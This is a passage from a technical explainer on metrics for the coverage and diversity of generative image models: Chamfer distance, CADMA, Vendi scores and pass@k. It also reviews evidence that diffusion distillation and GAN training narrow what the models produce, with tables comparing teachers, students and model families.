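Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from a real item to its K nearest generated samples

Lower values are better. In the seven-point example with K = 1, the generated points 0.5, 1.5 and 6 are 0.5, 0.5 and 4 from their nearest real points, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 5/3, or 1.67. The real points 0, 1, 2 and 10 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4 from their nearest generated points, so Chamfer-Coverage is 5.5/4, or 1.38. Unlike precision, recall and Coverage, both values reflect the gap around the point 6.

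Chamfer distance also changes gradually with the number of neighbours. Raising that number from 1 to 100 increased the one-step generator's Chamfer-Coverage from 10.65 to 15.24, while the generator's recall more than doubled.

A perfect model does not score zero, though. Comparing two different sets of 10,000 real ImageNet photographs gave a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59 and a Chamfer-Coverage of 10.57. The one-step generator scored 10.50 and 10.65, so its images were slightly closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs were. A Chamfer-Fidelity below the value for real photographs may mean a model stays in the dense parts of the data.

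The following table again uses the 50,000 real photographs that Vashist and colleagues sampled unevenly. FID was nearly the same for the second and fourth columns.

| | All classes equal | 100 classes make up 50% | 100 classes make up 90% | 500 of 1,000 classes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, k = 3 | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Chamfer-Fidelity | 11.21 | 11.21 | 11.23 | 11.19 |
| Chamfer-Coverage | 10.09 | 10.26 | 11.14 | 11.23 |

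Recall detects the missing classes but not the sharpening, and it rises slightly when the sharpening is extreme. Chamfer-Coverage responds to both. But it worsens by less than 2 percent when 100 classes make up half the images, and when they make up 90 percent, its value is nearly the same as when half the classes are missing.

Moderate sharpening has so little effect because the distance to the nearest sample shrinks slowly as samples become denser. If the data vary in d independent directions, this distance is proportional to n^(−1/d) for n samples. In the ImageNet features, going from 10,000 to 50,000 generated photographs lowered Chamfer-Coverage from 10.57 to 9.56, which corresponds to d of about 16. At d = 16, generating a mode at a third of its correct frequency increases the distances there by only 7 percent. For the five-cell sharpened model as a whole, Chamfer-Coverage would be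 about 0.5 percent worse than for a perfect model, assuming a perfect model has the same distances in every cell.

Vashist and colleagues treat the fall in Chamfer distance from 10.57 to 9.56 as an advantage, because more samples cover the data more densely. Räisä and colleagues instead want a score that stabilizes once there are about 1,000 items. A score meant to describe the model rather than one batch of its output should not depend on the number of samples drawn. Chamfer distance does depend on it, so comparisons that use it need equal sample sizes.

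In very high dimensions, Chamfer distance can even be better for a completely collapsed model than for a perfect one. With 1,000 samples on the sphere of radius 1 in 128 dimensions, a perfect model's nearest sample lies about 1.2 from each real point. A model that always produced the centre of the sphere would lie exactly 1 from every real point, so it would score better on both fidelity and coverage. This is less of a problem for the ImageNet features if they really behave like 16-dimensional data, because nearest neighbours are then much closer together.

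### Matching samples one to one

A single generated sample can lie in many real balls at once and make them all count as covered. *CADMA*, also from 2026, prevents this by pairing items. A real item and a generated sample may form a pair if the sample lies in the real item's ball, whose radius can be no larger than the average radius. Each item can belong to only one pair, and a standard algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. With N items in each set, the three scores are

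capacity-aware coverage = (number of pairs)/N

drop score = (real items whose ball contains a generated sample − number of pairs)/N

collapse score = (generated samples inside a real ball − number of pairs)/N

Apart from the limited radii, the drop score is therefore Coverage minus capacity-aware coverage, and the collapse score is precision minus capacity-aware coverage.

With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated items in the five-cell example, the data contain 400 As and the sharpened model generates 533, so pairing leaves 133 generated As over. There are 100 real Ds and 33 generated ones, which leaves 67 real Ds unpaired. The scores below for the repaired metrics assume that the cells lie far apart and that pairing within them succeeds whenever the numbers allow. Chamfer distance treats items in the same cell as identical and items in different cells as 1 apart.

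| | Perfect model | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped Density | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Clipped Coverage | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 1 | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.90 |
| Drop score | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.10 |
| Collapse score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0 |

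The three scores of *CADMA* give a different pattern for each model. Capacity-aware coverage equals the height of the precision-recall curve at λ = 1 and cannot by itself tell dropping from overspread. The collapse score is positive only when the model makes too much of something real, so it is positive for both mode-seeking models and zero for the overspread one. The names are misleading, since the drop score is 0 for the dropping model. A cell that the model never produces has no generated samples in its balls, so it lowers only capacity-aware coverage.

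Tests on CIFAR-10 photographs followed the same pattern. When the researchers moved samples from nine classes into the tenth, the collapse score rose steadily, while the drop score rose and then fell once the nine classes had nearly disappeared. When they instead replaced samples with pictures from classes outside the data, the drop score rose and the collapse score stayed low, as with the overspread model.

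The paper also measured each metric's error against the correct coverage, which falls linearly as samples move into one class. On CIFAR-10 the average error was 0.039 for capacity-aware coverage, 0.051 for Clipped Coverage, 0.239 for Coverage and 0.252 for recall. This comparison is unfair to recall because the "correct" line is the probability that the data and the model share, whereas recall estimates how much of the data's support the model covers, and that stays complete until the other classes disappear.

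Raising the guidance of a diffusion model from 1.5 to 4 shows why one coverage number is not enough. Capacity-aware coverage rose from 0.786 to 0.826, but the collapse score more than tripled, from 0.042 to 0.145. The two scores add up to precision, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97, while Coverage slipped from 0.87 to 0.86. More generated images landed among real ones, but many of them fell in regions that already had enough.

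*CADMA* needs a large enough k, because with a small k even two matching sets leave many items unpaired. The tests on artificial changes used k = 70, and the comparisons of image generators used k = 20. The two sets also have to be the same size, since any surplus of generated samples would count as collapse. The method has so far been tested only on images and artificial points.

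## Repeated samples from one prompt, and what they show about distilled image models

Precision, recall and their repaired versions all need a set of real items to compare against. People use a text-to-image model one prompt at a time, and most prompts have no such set. Nobody has thousands of real photographs of a couch and a horse in which each arrangement appears as often as it should. COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that researchers often use for testing, has only one photograph for each caption.

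Researchers often compare images pooled from thousands of prompts with real photographs, which can hide a collapse within each prompt. Suppose one feature has variance 1 over all photographs, with 0.9 from differences between prompts and 0.1 from differences among images for the same prompt. A model that returned a single average image for each prompt would have a pooled standard deviation of √0.9, or about 0.949. Its Fréchet distance from the photographs would be (1 − 0.949)², or about 0.003, which few people would notice. To see the collapse, researchers have to draw many images from the same prompt, changing only the starting noise.

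### Measuring variety within a prompt

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance. Generate several images from one prompt, embed them, and compare every pair:

D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of images)

D is 0 if all the images have the same embedding, and it rises as they differ more. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports D for four diffusion models and for distilled students that imitate them in four steps. For the image models, the researchers drew 10 images for each of 100 prompts.

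| Model | Teacher's D | Student's D |
|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 0.501 | 0.337 |

Every student's samples varied less than its teacher's. The video row uses a different embedding and different prompts, so its values can't be compared with the others.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, object that mean pairwise distance loses sensitivity as variety grows. With N equally common and wholly distinct kinds of image, D is 1 − 1/N. Going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.950 to 0.975. Their own measure, the Vendi score, doubles in both cases. It takes three steps:

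1. Fill a matrix K with the similarity of every pair of the n images, using a kernel for which identical images have similarity 1.
2. Divide K by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n, which are never negative and add up to one.
3. Compute exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct images. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so their score is 1.75.

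*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores. The score of order a is (Σ λ^a)^(1/(1−a)), and the original is the limit as a approaches 1. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items. The infinite order, which is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, is the most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplication.

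For the five cells, treated as wholly distinct, the eigenvalues are simply the cells' probabilities:

| | Data | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Vendi score | 3.60 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Vendi score, order ½ | 3.78 | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Vendi score, infinite order | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.78 |

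The Vendi scores in the second row equal the Inception Scores given earlier, because both formulas reduce to the same entropy here. They barely separate dropping from sharpening. The order-½ scores separate them more clearly, because the sharpened model still produces D and a low order gives rare cells more weight. But the overspread model scores higher than the data in every row, so a high score is not evidence of coverage. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, since the score is computed without real data.

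Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026), in *TWIST*, explain why the problem affects every score that uses only pairwise similarities. Rotating all of a set's embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged. Such a score is therefore the same whether the images vary as real images do or by the same amount in some other way. A model that made four kinds of five-legged animal in the proportions 4:3:2:1 would match the data's Vendi score of 3.60 exactly.

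They solve this by using the teacher's images for the same prompt as the reference. They train a small network that changes the student's starting noise until the student's images vary in the same directions as the teacher's, and by the same amounts. They tested this on a student that covered three of eight clusters in the plane. Their method recovered all eight, while methods that only push samples apart either failed to recover the missing clusters or produced points outside the data. Because the teacher is the reference, the comparison shows only what distillation lost and can't detect anything the teacher had already missed.

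### Pass@k and best-of-k

Another approach replaces the reference set with a check of whether each image is correct. Researchers who test code generators ask how often at least one of k attempts at a problem works, and call this pass@k. For images, an automatic evaluator checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for. If an image for a given prompt passes with probability s, then

pass@k = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − s)^k

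In practice s is unknown, so researchers draw n images for each prompt, with n at least k, and count the number c that pass. Their estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing image. If one of four images passes, three of the six possible pairs contain no passing image, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. On average, the estimate equals the true value.

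A model can lead at k = 1 and trail at larger k. This happens to model 2 if it passes half of the prompts with probability 0.8 and never passes the rest, while model 1 passes every prompt with probability 0.3.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More attempts help model 1 but not model 2, because all of model 2's successes come from prompts it already passes easily. Among models with the same pass@1, the one that succeeds equally often on every prompt has the highest pass@k at every larger k.

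Mode-seeking can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives the five-cell distribution for each of two prompts, but only A is correct for one prompt and only D is correct for the other.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Dropping model | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Sharpened model | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Overspread model | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

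The sharpened model leads at k = 1 because it makes A more often, but it falls behind from k = 3 because it rarely makes D. The dropping model never passes the second prompt, so its score cannot exceed 0.5. The overspread model wastes a tenth of its images but catches up as k grows.

Pass@k does not measure variety among correct images. A model that returned the same correct image every time would score 1 at every k, so a fair test of coverage also needs a measure of variety, such as mean pairwise distance.

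Some evaluators give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Best-of-k is then the expected highest score among k images. To estimate it from n images, researchers average the highest score over every possible set of k. For three images with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three possible pairs have highest scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the best-of-2 estimate is about 0.77.

### The effect of guidance

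*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (September 2026) applied both measures to guidance and then to distillation. Guidance served as a check, because researchers already knew that it trades variety for quality. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated images at guidance scales of 1 (no guidance), 3.5 and 7. GenEval2, a benchmark that breaks each prompt into separate requirements, supplied the scores.

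At k = 1, a guidance scale of 7 gave the highest score. A scale of 3.5 overtook it after a few images and stayed ahead, and the unguided model eventually overtook the scale of 7 too. On GenAI-Bench, another benchmark of how well images follow prompts, the unguided model passed the strongly guided one at k = 16 and led by 4 percentage points at k = 256.

The success rates of individual prompts explain the reversal. As guidance rose, more prompts succeeded nearly every time, but more also failed in all 256 attempts. This left fewer prompts in between, where extra attempts help. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, more prompts failed every attempt at a guidance scale of 7 than with no guidance.

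Moderate guidance did not always have this drawback. For FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, a scale of 3.5 stayed ahead at every k. The researchers caution that very strong guidance creates visible artifacts, which an evaluator may reject, so a lower curve may not mean less variety.

### Five students and their teachers

Developers train few-step students with several kinds of objective, and often combine them:

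- In distribution matching distillation (DMD), training adds noise to an image that the student has made. The teacher estimates the direction in which its own density rises at that noisy image. An auxiliary network, which keeps training on the student's output, does the same for the student's density. The difference between the two directions shows how to change the student's image. This minimizes the reverse KL at many noise levels, as described earlier. A later version, DMD2, adds a GAN discriminator that sees real images.
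- Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) combines imitation of the teacher with a discriminator.
- Consistency distillation follows the teacher's path from noise to image, and trains the student to predict the same endpoint from neighbouring points on that path. MeanFlow is similar, but the student learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path.

The study compared five released students (SD3.5-Large-Turbo, Sana-Sprint, Qwen-Image-Lightning, Z-Image-Turbo and LCM-SDXL) with their slower teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images for each prompt. Every student outperformed its teacher at k = 1. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the teacher overtook the student somewhere between k = 2 and k = 256.

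The table shows four of the pairs on GenAI-Bench, counting an image as a pass if the evaluator scored it at 0.8 or more.

| Student | k at which the teacher takes the lead | Prompts the teacher never passed | Prompts the student never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 8 | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| Sana-Sprint | 8 | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Lightning | 4 | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 8 | 7.0% | 17.8% |

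Users who draw one image are better off with any of these students than with the teacher. If they draw eight and keep the best, the teacher would do as well or better, but it would need much more computation.

LCM-SDXL, which uses consistency distillation, stayed ahead of its teacher on all four benchmarks, except that with the 0.8 threshold on GenAI-Bench, the teacher overtook it at k = 256 by less than half a percentage point. Sana-Sprint combines consistency distillation with a discriminator, and its teacher overtook it. The researchers therefore do not attribute Sana-Sprint's loss of coverage to consistency distillation.

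They also compared the variety among correct images, using 100 images from each model for three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its Turbo student both passed every time. The teacher's mean pairwise distance was 2.5 to 3.4 times the student's, a difference that pass@k could not detect.

Evaluators sometimes pass a wrong image, and the chance of at least one such error grows over 256 attempts. To estimate the error rate, the researchers scored images against unrelated prompts. One of 3,200 mismatched pairs passed on GenEval2, and none of 2,108 passed on GenAI-Bench. Even at the upper 95 percent confidence bounds, the error rates were too low to explain the gaps between teachers and students. Nearly correct images could still mislead an evaluator more often than unrelated ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis, counting a prompt as solved only after two passes. The teachers still overtook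 the students, at a k no more than twice as large as before.

The exact crossover is less reliable. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the teachers of SD3.5-Large-Turbo and Sana-Sprint took the lead only near the limit of 256 images.

### One teacher, three objectives

The five pairs differ in architecture and training data as well as in objective, so the researchers also distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student three times, using one million images and changing only the objective. They drew 128 images for each GenEval2 prompt and compared the students with the 50-step teacher. The table describes the students at the last checkpoint, with the guidance scale in brackets.

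| Objective | Best-of-k compared with the teacher | Pairwise distance during training |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 (3.5) | Ahead at small k, behind at large k | Fell sharply |
| DMD2 (1) | Ahead, by less and less as k grew | Fell |
| DMD2 (7) | Behind from k = 8, by more than 11 points at k = 64 | Fell |
| ADD (3.5) | Ahead up to k = 16, behind at 32 and 64 | Steady, but well below the teacher's |
| MeanFlow (3.5) | Ahead throughout | Steady |

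As training continued, the DMD2 students' scores at k = 64 rose and then fell, while MeanFlow's kept rising, so a comparison at a different checkpoint could give a different result. DMD2 lost coverage late in training even at a guidance scale of 1, and higher scales made the loss worse. The researchers conclude that guidance amplifies the loss but does not fully explain it.

This is the most direct evidence that the choice of objective matters, but it comes from one teacher at a modest 512 × 512 pixels. It also does not test distribution matching alone, because the DMD2 students were trained with a discriminator too.

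### Few-step video

The study repeated the test on video models that generate frames in order, using Wan2.1 as the teacher. The video benchmark VBench has 16 dimensions, seven for visual quality and nine for how well the content matches the prompt. For each dimension, the researchers generated 64 videos from each of 20 prompts.

Two students trained by distribution matching, Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing, scored higher than Wan at first but soon fell behind as k grew. A consistency-distilled version of Causal-Forcing had lower quality scores than Wan at every k, but its content scores tended to catch up. Consistency distillation preserved more variety here but visibly reduced quality, so the steady lead of LCM-SDXL and MeanFlow over their teachers may not carry over to video.

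The paper notes two general limits. Pass@k measures access to images that a particular benchmark accepts, not every kind of variety a person might want. Drawing hundreds of images per prompt is also expensive, which restricted the number of models tested, especially proprietary ones.

### Is reverse KL the cause?

The usual explanation is that distribution matching minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. This is plausible, but some of the evidence does not fit it. *DistillAlign* (2026) gives this explanation for video, and so does *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which adds that a student restricted to four steps can represent fewer distributions and so is more likely to settle on the dominant mode. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) describes the mechanism more concretely, explaining that training only corrects images the student makes, so if the student never makes images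 from a mode, training cannot teach it to recover that mode.

Several of the students that lost coverage did not use reverse KL. SD3.5-Large-Turbo is an ADD student, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), and Sana-Sprint and the FLUX student with ADD also used a discriminator. The original GAN objective can also favour one mode, as described earlier, so these cases fit the broader claim that mode-seeking objectives reduce coverage. DMD2 uses both reverse KL and a discriminator, and the coverage study cannot separate their effects.

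The version of DMD that developers use for text-to-image models also differs from the theory. It applies guidance to the teacher's score but not to the student's. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) shows that the resulting correction is then a sum of two parts:

(teacher's score − student's score) + (w − 1) · (teacher's score − teacher's score without the prompt)

The first part is the reverse-KL correction. The second is guidance, which does not depend on the student's distribution. In the paper's experiments, guidance alone turned a slow model into a good few-step generator whose images were close in content to the full method's. With continued training on guidance alone, the images became oversaturated and training finally collapsed. Reverse KL alone gave much weaker images, but adding it to guidance kept training stable.

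A student that matched its guided target perfectly would therefore be narrower than the unguided teacher, whichever direction of KL it was trained with. *Decoupled DMD* measured quality, not variety, so it does not show how much of the lost coverage comes from guidance. The FLUX comparison suggests that some of the loss remains at a guidance scale of 1. But FLUX.1-dev takes guidance strength as a network input instead of combining two scores, so setting the scale to 1 does not remove exactly the second part of the formula.

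Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) tested the direction of the divergence more directly in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*. They kept the DMD2 recipe, including its discriminator, and changed only the divergence. The table gives Recall for one-step students on two datasets of small photographs.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step teacher | 0.63 | 0.68 |
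| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Changing the divergence recovered most of the small loss on CIFAR-10 and almost none on ImageNet. For text-to-image students based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance had a larger effect than the choice of divergence. Raising the guidance scale from 1.75 to 5 increased FID from 8.17 to 15.23 with reverse KL and from 7.42 to 14.25 with Jensen–Shannon. Switching between the two divergences changed FID by only about one point at either scale. These numbers are weak evidence about sharpening, because Recall does not detect it and FID does not separate it from other faults.

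The effect is small partly because changing the divergence only multiplies each correction by a weight, as Xu and colleagues show. This weight is the same factor that Wang and Yu found for the speed of samples. The corrections still apply only to images that the student makes, so the mechanism in *Data-Forcing Distillation* also holds for this form of forward KL. A weight of any size has no effect on a mode that the student's images cannot reach, even with noise added.

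The source of the training images may matter more. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by this source. Consistency distillation trains on real images or the teacher's images, so the student keeps encountering every mode in them, while distribution matching trains on the student's own images. When Zheng and colleagues scaled up consistency distillation alone, fine details suffered. Adding a distribution-matching term brought quality roughly level with DMD2's, and the videos stayed more varied than DMD2's. This supports mixing the two kinds of training, but it does not isolate the effect of the images, because the methods also differ in their loss functions.

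The loss of variety is also concentrated in the first sampling step. Tang and colleagues had the SD3-Medium teacher carry out only the first of the student's four steps. Mean pairwise distance rose from 0.214 to 0.312, which was 91 percent of the gain from replacing further steps as well. The other three steps came from the same DMD training, yet they preserved most of the differences from the first step. A full account of the collapse would have to explain why the same objective reduces variety most at the noisiest step, where the overall composition of an image takes shape.

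The hybrid's value of 0.312 is also higher than the teacher's 0.269, so recovering the teacher's distribution cannot fully explain it. Tang and colleagues then trained a small correction to the student's first step, which raised the distance to 0.294 without using the teacher during sampling. FID improved from 37.4 to 33.5, while two scores that predict human preference fell slightly. For the Wan video student, a similar correction raised the distance from 0.337 to 0.429 but made the videos match their prompts slightly less well. Tang and colleagues therefore do not treat the added variety as proof of better coverage. They tested only flow-matching transformers, so the first step may matter less in other kinds of diffusion model.

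## Do GANs, VAEs, diffusion and autoregressive image models differ?

Comparing a student with its teacher shows what one training method does to one model, but the best-known claims about mode-seeking are about whole families of image models. In the usual textbook account, GANs are mode-seeking and make sharp images with limited variety, VAEs and autoregressive models cover the data but make more implausible images, and diffusion models both cover the data and make good images.

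### The reasons given for each family

A GAN's generator learns only from the images it makes. The discriminator scores those images, and training changes the generator to raise the scores. If the generator never makes a certain kind of photograph, that kind adds nothing directly to the generator's loss.

Maximum likelihood training instead evaluates the model on real images. It minimizes forward KL, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for missing a mode. In a VAE, the resulting coverage usually comes with blur. The decoder typically minimizes squared error, so when several training images share nearly the same code, the output that minimizes the error is their average, which may not look like a real image.

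Most autoregressive image models generate a sequence of discrete tokens, and a separately trained decoder turns the tokens into a picture. The argument that likelihood training encourages mode covering therefore applies only to the tokens. If the conversion from pictures to tokens loses some variety, likelihood training cannot bring it back.

For diffusion models, the link to forward KL takes a few steps. Let x₀ be a training image and x₁ to x_T increasingly noisy versions of it. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and draws each x_{t−1} from a Gaussian whose mean m(x_t) comes from the network. In training, where x₀ is available, the correct distribution for x_{t−1} is also a Gaussian, and a simple formula gives its mean μ(x_t, x₀). The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ_t² is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ_t². Adding up the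 steps gives a bound on the maximum likelihood loss:

−log q(x₀) ≤ constant + Σ_t average of ‖μ(x_t, x₀) − m(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

Averaged over the data, the left side is the forward KL plus a constant. Reducing the squared errors therefore lowers an upper bound on the forward KL. Developers often drop the factor 1/(2σ_t²), which puts less weight on the last steps, where fine detail forms.

The good images from diffusion models are usually explained by how easy each step is. A VAE's decoder has to describe a whole image with one simple distribution, whereas a diffusion step only removes a little noise, and a Gaussian is nearly exact if the step is small enough. The model can then come close to the data distribution p, and the closer it is, the less the direction of the KL matters.

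### Why GANs lose modes

Researchers have disagreed about whether the choice of divergence causes mode collapse in GANs. Ferenc Huszár argued in 2015 that it does, because a GAN approximately minimizes Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a finite penalty for a missing mode, unlike the forward KL minimized by maximum likelihood. Ian Goodfellow disagreed in a 2016 tutorial, pointing out that GANs trained to approximate forward KL with the f-GAN method still made sharp images and still produced few modes.

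Goodfellow also argued that reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent, but GANs often produce fewer. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the data have many equally common, well-separated modes, and the generator reproduces a share w of the modes perfectly.

| Share of modes reproduced, w | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
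| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both divergences decrease each time the generator covers another mode, so neither explains why a generator that could produce every mode would produce only a tenth of them.

Goodfellow blamed the training procedure for mode collapse in GANs. In theory, the discriminator should reach its optimum for each version of the generator. If the order is reversed and the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator, its best response is to turn every noise input into the image that the discriminator scores highest. In practice, training alternates between small updates of the two networks, and nothing guarantees that it behaves like the first order rather than the second.

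The divergence can still matter for a reason the calculation leaves out. A network that maps a connected cloud of noise to images continuously cannot make two separate modes without also making some images in between. Suppose reaching a mode with a share m of the data requires putting a share b of the samples in empty space. Given the penalties described earlier, minimising forward KL favours reaching the mode, while minimising reverse KL favours dropping it. Jensen–Shannon penalises the two errors equally, so minimising it favours dropping the mode if m is smaller than b. The divergence matters less with a flexible generator, which can make b very small.

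Li and Farnia tested the effect of the divergence on mixtures of 8 and 25 Gaussians by training f-GANs that were otherwise identical. The reverse-KL version was mode-seeking and the forward-KL version was not, which supports Huszár. Separately, they used the original GAN loss and limited how steeply the discriminator's output could change. The fit covered the modes when the limit was tight and was mode-seeking when it was loose. But the original GAN also captured more modes with the deeper generator mentioned earlier, which supports Goodfellow's point that the objective is not the only cause.

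Results on two-dimensional mixtures may not carry over to photographs, and the evidence from images is less direct. Li and Farnia mention two large studies that found similar FIDs for different GAN losses. They correctly object that equal FIDs do not imply equal quality and diversity, so those studies cannot settle whether the losses differ in either.

Other experiments kept the basic GAN loss but changed the training. As described earlier, DCGAN went from producing 99 digit combinations to all 1,000 when the discriminator received several samples at once, although this also changes which distributions the discriminator compares. Several later GANs also produced all 1,000, so adversarial training does not inevitably drop modes on that scale.

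Lin and colleagues report a similar effect on CIFAR-10 with StyleGAN2, a successor of StyleGAN:

| Training | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.673 | 0.425 | 0.637 |
| No augmentation, with pairing | 0.677 | 0.423 | 0.731 |
| Augmentation | 0.635 | 0.575 | 0.780 |
| Augmentation, with pairing | 0.638 | 0.578 | 0.784 |

Augmentation applies random changes to the images that the discriminator sees. Runs with augmentation had substantially higher recall and Coverage, but they were also about three times as long and used a weaker gradient penalty, so the table does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Pairing, the paper's own method, trains an extra network to identify which noise input produced each image, and rewards the generator for images that make this possible. Without augmentation, pairing raised Coverage and left recall unchanged. This fits the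 paper's claim that different noise inputs had been producing nearly the same image.

A GAN can reach every mode and still produce samples that are too narrow within each one. On the grid of 25 Gaussians, a plain GAN in the same paper had a recall of 0.947 but a Coverage of only 0.218. R3GAN, a 2024 design with a newer loss, still bunched its samples on two simpler toy problems. The divergence seems to matter most for small generators. Training methods can prevent most mode-dropping in larger ones, but narrowing within modes is harder to remove.

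### A hundred thousand images from each model

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues published 32 sets of scores for image generators, counting different sizes, step counts and training variants separately. For each, they compared 100,000 generated images with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, using DINOv2 embeddings and k = 1, and repeated the test three times. The table shows some of these scores. Lower is better for FID and both Chamfer distances, which the paper multiplies by 100.

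| Model | Family | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 6.67 | 0.06 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.09 | 0.18 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | Diffusion | 1.92 | 0.35 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow | 1.74 | 0.36 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| JiT-H/16 | Diffusion | 1.65 | 0.40 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 1.63 | 0.38 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
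| LlamaGen-L | Autoregressive | 4.13 | 0.23 | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| RAR-XL | Autoregressive | 1.19 | 0.25 | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| IMM, 1 step | Few-step | 8.11 | 0.38 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| IMM, 8 steps | Few-step | 1.69 | 0.44 | 63.6 | 54.9 |

VAR generates an image from coarse to fine resolution. LlamaGen uses a language model architecture, and RAR trains on image tokens in random orders. Inductive moment matching (IMM) takes one to eight steps.

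Judged by these embeddings, the GANs have the worst coverage, as the textbook account predicts. The account also predicts high fidelity, but the GANs make less realistic images. BigGAN has the worst Chamfer-Fidelity of all the models tested, and StyleGAN-XL has the lowest precision, 0.08.

FID hides many of these differences. StyleGAN-XL and DiT differ by only 0.17 in FID, but by 18 points in Chamfer-Fidelity and almost 9 in Chamfer-Coverage. JiT and the eight-step IMM have nearly equal FIDs, but JiT is better on both Chamfer distances. RAR has a far lower FID than DiT, but covers less by both coverage metrics.

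A set of 100,000 DiT images covered ImageNet about as closely as 10,000 to 30,000 real photographs would, while the same number of images from StyleGAN-XL or BigGAN covered it less closely than 10,000 photographs. With the same network but without normalizing the embeddings, Chamfer-Coverage (lower is better) was 29.7 for DiT, 34.5 for StyleGAN-XL and 38.6 for BigGAN, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 photographs and 28.2 for 30,000.

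Likelihood training does not guarantee better coverage than diffusion. LlamaGen and RAR both have lower recall and worse Chamfer-Coverage than DiT, while VAR-d30 is slightly better than DiT on both. The three autoregressive models share the same basic objective, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as the tokens, the size of the network or the sampling settings.

One-step IMM is harder to judge, because its recall is higher than DiT's but its Chamfer-Coverage is worse. Vashist and colleagues take this as evidence that recall is unreliable. That is plausible, because Naeem and colleagues found that widely scattered images inflate recall. But Chamfer-Coverage can understate coverage, because an image with visible faults is further from every photograph, so poor quality raises the distance even if no mode is missing. When IMM uses eight steps instead of one, its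 Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage improve together, while its recall rises only from 0.38 to 0.44, with a peak at two steps. Recall and Chamfer-Coverage together therefore do not show whether one-step IMM produces more kinds of image than DiT.

Comparing models with similar Chamfer-Fidelity avoids part of this problem. BigGAN and the one-step IMM have similar fidelity, but BigGAN's Chamfer-Coverage is almost 11 points worse. StyleGAN-XL's is about 5 points worse than that of TiTok-L32, a model that represents each image with 32 tokens, although their recall is almost the same. So the GANs cover less than the models they are compared with here, even at similar fidelity. The same comparison gives mixed results for autoregressive models. VAR-d24, a smaller version of VAR, has almost the same fidelity as DiT, the same recall and slightly better Chamfer-Coverage. But LlamaGen's Chamfer-Coverage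 is 3 points worse than SiT's at similar fidelity.

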